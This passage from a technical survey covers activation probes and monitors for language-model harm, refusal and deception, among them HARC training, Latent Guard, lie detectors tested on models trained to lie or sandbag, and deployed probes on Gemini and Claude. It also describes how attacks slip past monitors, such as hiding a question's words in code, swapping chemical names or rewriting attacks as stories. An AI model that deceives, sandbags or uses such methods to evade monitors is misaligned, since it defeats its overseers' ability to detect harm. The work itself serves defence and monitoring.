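*HARC* addresses requests that a model represents as harmful but answers anyway. It acts where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most separate, which is at layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For a harmful request, it minimises

$$L = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the vector at the end of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the refusal direction and the vector at a template token after it. The loss reaches zero once both cosines are at least $m = 0.5$. For harmless requests, training pushes both to zero or below. A second pair of terms does the same for the average vector over the first 32 reply tokens. No term links the two signals directly, but training raises them together, and the two directions become more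 alike in the trained layers.

The table shows each result before and after training. The harm score is the average rating of replies to four kinds of jailbreak, rescaled to 0–100, so it is not the share of successful attacks. XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusals of acceptable requests.

| Model | Harm score | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 → 9.2 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 66.8 → 67.0 |
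| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2 → 13.3 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 71.4 → 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.8 → 6.4 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 79.3 → 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3 → 14.8 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 79.8 → 78.5 |

The smaller models became safer with almost no side effects. The larger ones refused more acceptable requests, about four to five times as many on CoCoNot. The paper nevertheless describes these refusals as close to the original level.

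Part of the gain comes from ordinary refusal training. On three of the jailbreaks, training on refusals with a penalty for changing harmless answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from 49 to 23, and adding the coupling terms lowered it to 12. Coupling only at the prompt or only in the reply did about as well. Coupling helped Qwen2.5-7B more, lowering its score from 40 to 17. Requests disguised as code remained the hardest case, with a score of 29 in the trained Llama, because they produce little harm signal for the training to strengthen.

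These results suggest that late layers can also be useful to a defender. A prompt writer cannot edit them, and a change there can act on harm signals from all the earlier layers. The protection is weak against someone who can alter the weights. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, roughly as many as for ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, an older method that changes activations more broadly, remained partly effective until about 400. The paper attributes HARC's fragility to its focus on a small subspace, which also limits how much it reduces the model's abilities.

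## Does late commitment make these behaviours easier to monitor?

Late commitment might help a developer more than an attacker. If a model represents harm or truth in its middle layers and settles its behaviour later, a probe between those points could detect something that doesn't show in the reply. Results from the looped model Ouro are encouraging, since a probe could detect harm after one loop, when one version of the model had lost most of its ability to refuse.

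Such a probe could give an early warning before the pass ends, but this is of little use, because a pass usually takes a fraction of a second and the software can hold back the token until the last layer has run. The probe could also reveal a judgement that the reply doesn't reflect, for example that a request is harmful when the model is about to comply. This is much more useful, because someone who reads only the reply may have no way to recover that judgement. The probe can do this only if the judgement stays separate from the behaviour, and late commitment helps only by leaving more layers in which the two can differ.

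### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard on the finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Latent Guard compares the vector at the last token of the user's instruction with two groups of earlier vectors, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it accepted. If the vector is closer to the harmful group, the system can cut off the reply.

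Latent Guard was about as accurate as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, and sometimes better. Its largest reported advantage was on harmful requests that use persuasion to get past the model's training. With Qwen2, it classified 75 per cent of these correctly, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

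The harmfulness signal survives fine-tuning on harmful requests, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could keep using the guard after a customer has trained the refusals away. But such training targets refusal, and the guard might stop working after training that targets it. Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the guard.

Latent Guard still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, and its accuracy on selected prompts doesn't indicate how often it would interrupt ordinary users. Latent Guard also depends on the model recognising harm, so it would have less to detect in the reworded and code-disguised requests that weaken the harm signal.

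### Models trained to give false answers

The hope that a probe can recover a truth the model doesn't tell rests partly on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned 96 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the models learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob.

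They fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers the probes mostly kept giving the right answer instead of following Bob's errors. The score was the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

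The best method recovered 89 per cent of the AUROC gap between the floor and the ceiling. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent. With an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75 per cent means an AUROC of about 0.79, which is useful but far from reliable.

Early layers held little signal, and probes on later layers transferred less predictably. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the earliest layer $l$ that satisfies

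$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\geq\; 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

on ordinary validation data. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. This supports the idea of reading a model before its output takes shape. However, these models had learned a simple rule for one name while continuing to give true answers for another, so they had good reason to keep computing the truth. They had no training in hiding it.

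### Trained liars and ordinary thresholds

Early results on deception were also encouraging. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models above 7 billion and over 90 per cent on versions of the larger models trained to reason. The researchers also found as many as nearly 100 separate directions that carried information about deception. With so many directions, a probe can rely on one that works on its training data but fails on other data.

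Another probe from 2025, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models to lie. One kind of model believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately answered maths questions badly. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5.

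The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell, but only 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, though the training examples favoured it by design.

The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it scored a lie above an honest reply about three-quarters of the time. But a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two. A developer would have the same problem, and would have no collection of the model's real lies for setting a better threshold.

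Tests at strict thresholds give similar results. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four models. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent of honest replies, no detector caught more than 47 per cent of any model's lies.

In these tests, a probe's layer affected how well it distinguished lies from honest replies. When Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, a probe at layer 20 of 80 had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the replies well but still flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

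Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found the same gap with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8 per cent of deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The probe read GLM's activations while GLM processed transcripts that other models had written, so it may have detected signs of deception in the text, but it couldn't access the hidden judgements of the models that wrote it.

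### Probes that read the topic, the wording or the planned answer

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which is often easier to detect than a lie. In the hazardous-question cases, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues found that directions based on deceptive characters mainly tracked this wording. When lies and honest denials used identical words, these directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen.

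The researchers then built a direction representing whether a model knows the answer. They gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, and inserted the same denial after every question. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The approach is promising, although the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form.

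Whether a model follows instructions is another confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then supplied either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say. The table gives AUROC for four of the probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

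| Training data | False replies in character, true replies as assistant | Both replies placed under the character's prompt | Truth conflicts with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

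In the first column, a probe can succeed by detecting the character's prompt, because every false reply came with one. The second column removes this cue, and two probes drop below chance. The last column suggests that the first three probes treat obedience as a sign of truth. The fourth probe, designed by von Klinski and colleagues, was trained partly on examples where truth and obedience conflict, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.976 in the second column is better evidence that the added examples helped.

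This probe reads the end-of-turn token, the marker after the assistant's reply, at the earliest layer with the best validation score. For most probes, this was a middle layer. The drawback of using this token is that the probe can evaluate a reply only after the model has finished it.

A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give, which is enough to work out the true answer when the model is lying and there are only two options. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used questions with more than two options, fitted its probes on honest answers and tested them where the model concealed what it knew. The two-option probe did no better than chance. A method that compared the options separately still identified the right one 89 per cent of the time when the model was deliberately underperforming, against a baseline of 36 per cent for material it didn't know.

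*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested a signal for whether an answer is correct by asking the model whether the answer was "incorrect" instead, so that the right verdict required the opposite word. The signal became less accurate, and the drop tended to be largest where the model most often gave the right verdict. The signal therefore partly reflected the word the model was about to output.

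Training a probe on better data can sometimes recover the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes fitted only on situations where the model cooperated could do worse than chance when it deceived, while a probe fitted on both kinds of situation recovered the truth perfectly. In one model, however, adding that probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The information was available to a monitor, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model used it to choose its answer.

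### Do hidden states know more than the answer?

There is less reason to use probes if the model's ordinary output already contains the same information. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) initially reported that it didn't. At about 70 per cent of a model's depth, the researchers subtracted the average vector for wrong answers from the average for right ones to get a direction. In five models, choosing the answer furthest along this direction beat choosing the one with the most probable wording by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions.

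The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and its conclusion has changed accordingly. In the current version, which covers 12 models, the direction scores below the model's own output in all 36 comparisons on knowledge questions. The exception is TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The original baseline was easy to beat because, by the measure of model output used there, the three smallest models chose the right answer only 35 to 44 per cent of the time.

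Other comparisons find small gains from using hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.0016 to 0.0596 in two models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. It also gives a reason to expect refusal and correctness to differ: the model must represent a refusal somewhere because it is the model's own decision, but it may not represent correctness at all, since that depends on the outside world.

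When a probe does outperform the model's answer, the answer may simply have a bad threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered yes because it scored "yes" above "no" on every trial. Shifting the scores by a constant removed much of the variation between 120 combinations of models, wordings and answer labels. The paper finds that real concealment exists but is small.

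Hidden states can, however, hold more information than the model's answer. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted on hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. A version of the method also worked without labelled examples of the statistic being estimated. A developer should still compare any probe with the model's output scores before concluding that it reveals hidden knowledge.

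### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes to detect dangerous requests. This is easier than detecting lies, because people can label a request as harmful without knowing what the model believes.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer, and only while the model processes the prompt. A simple linear probe that averages its score over all tokens failed on long prompts. These prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, so a 90-token attack would make up only about a ten-thousandth of the tokens being averaged. They instead selected a probe that scores overlapping ten-token windows and keeps the highest score.

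| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
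| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model monitor, because the model has already computed the activations. Sending the 8 per cent of requests the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe missed a high proportion of rewritten attacks, so accuracy can still fall a long way on new data. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

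Anthropic's monitor uses every layer at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compute the probability of harm at token $t$ as

$$p_t = \sigma\big(W^\top [h_{1,t};\, h_{2,t};\, \dots;\, h_{L,t}] + b\big)$$

where the brackets join the vectors from all $L$ layers into one long vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. Training gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it isn't penalised for treating a harmless opening as harmless. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

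If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of requests to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about 40 times less computation than a single large classifier that read everything. In about 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability.

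These results weaken the idea that a monitor has to read the layers between recognition and commitment. Anthropic's probe worked best when it wasn't limited to a single layer. A monitor only needs information that predicts harm, whether or not the model has already committed to its reply.

### When a monitor reads only the prompt

A probe at the end of the prompt can't detect a decision the model makes later. In Sarvam-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, refusals partly depended on the reasoning the model wrote. Personas can also drift over many turns. A monitor for such behaviour has to keep running during the reply.

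Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that exploit checks that read only the prompt. An attacker might scatter the words of a dangerous question among harmless functions in code and ask the model to put them together. The harm can often be detected only once the model starts to answer. Reading only the reply isn't enough either, because an attacker can ask the model to replace chemical names with harmless words. An earlier system with separate classifiers for prompts and replies had 0.0187 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.0089 for a classifier that read the reply together with its prompt.

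### Rare harm and false alarms

Most users don't ask for anything dangerous, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 90 per cent of harmful requests with false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. The share of alarms that are correct is

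$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 per cent. If the developer could cut false alarms to 0.05 per cent without losing detections, the probe would flag only about 50 harmless requests, and 64 per cent of alarms would be correct. For the rare behaviours that most worry developers, AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor is usable.

A second check can achieve much the same. If it confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and about 10 false alarms remain, so 89 per cent are correct. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers, which makes a probe a good choice to combine with a classifier.

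### Which layer and token to read

The evidence supports different monitors for the four properties:

| Property | What to look for | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harm that the model may recognise but not refuse | Middle layers, or all layers together | End of the user's instruction, then every token of the reply |
| Truthfulness | A statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say | Middle layers, tested on lies | End-of-turn token, or an average over the reply |
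| Persona | Movement away from the default assistant | Middle layers | Average over each reply, in every turn |
| Output language | A language the user didn't ask for | None; late layers for a warning before the first word | The words of the reply |

A refusal is easy to see in the text, so the monitor should look for harm instead. Truthfulness needs the most care, because the middle of the network isn't always early enough. In Llama-2-70b-chat, many truth probes began to follow the upcoming word after layer 23 of 80. A developer therefore has to test each layer on lies and can't rely on a fixed relative depth.

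The recommendation for persona is inferred from experiments with the Assistant Axis, where a model's distance from its usual character correlated only moderately with later harmful replies. Nobody has shown that monitoring this distance can flag harmful replies with few false alarms.

Output language hardly needs a probe, since ordinary software can identify it from a few words. Kompella and Mahajan found that a prompt's language was much harder to read from the middle layers of Sarvam-30B than from the first or last layers, so a middle layer that suits a harm monitor can be among the worst for a language monitor.
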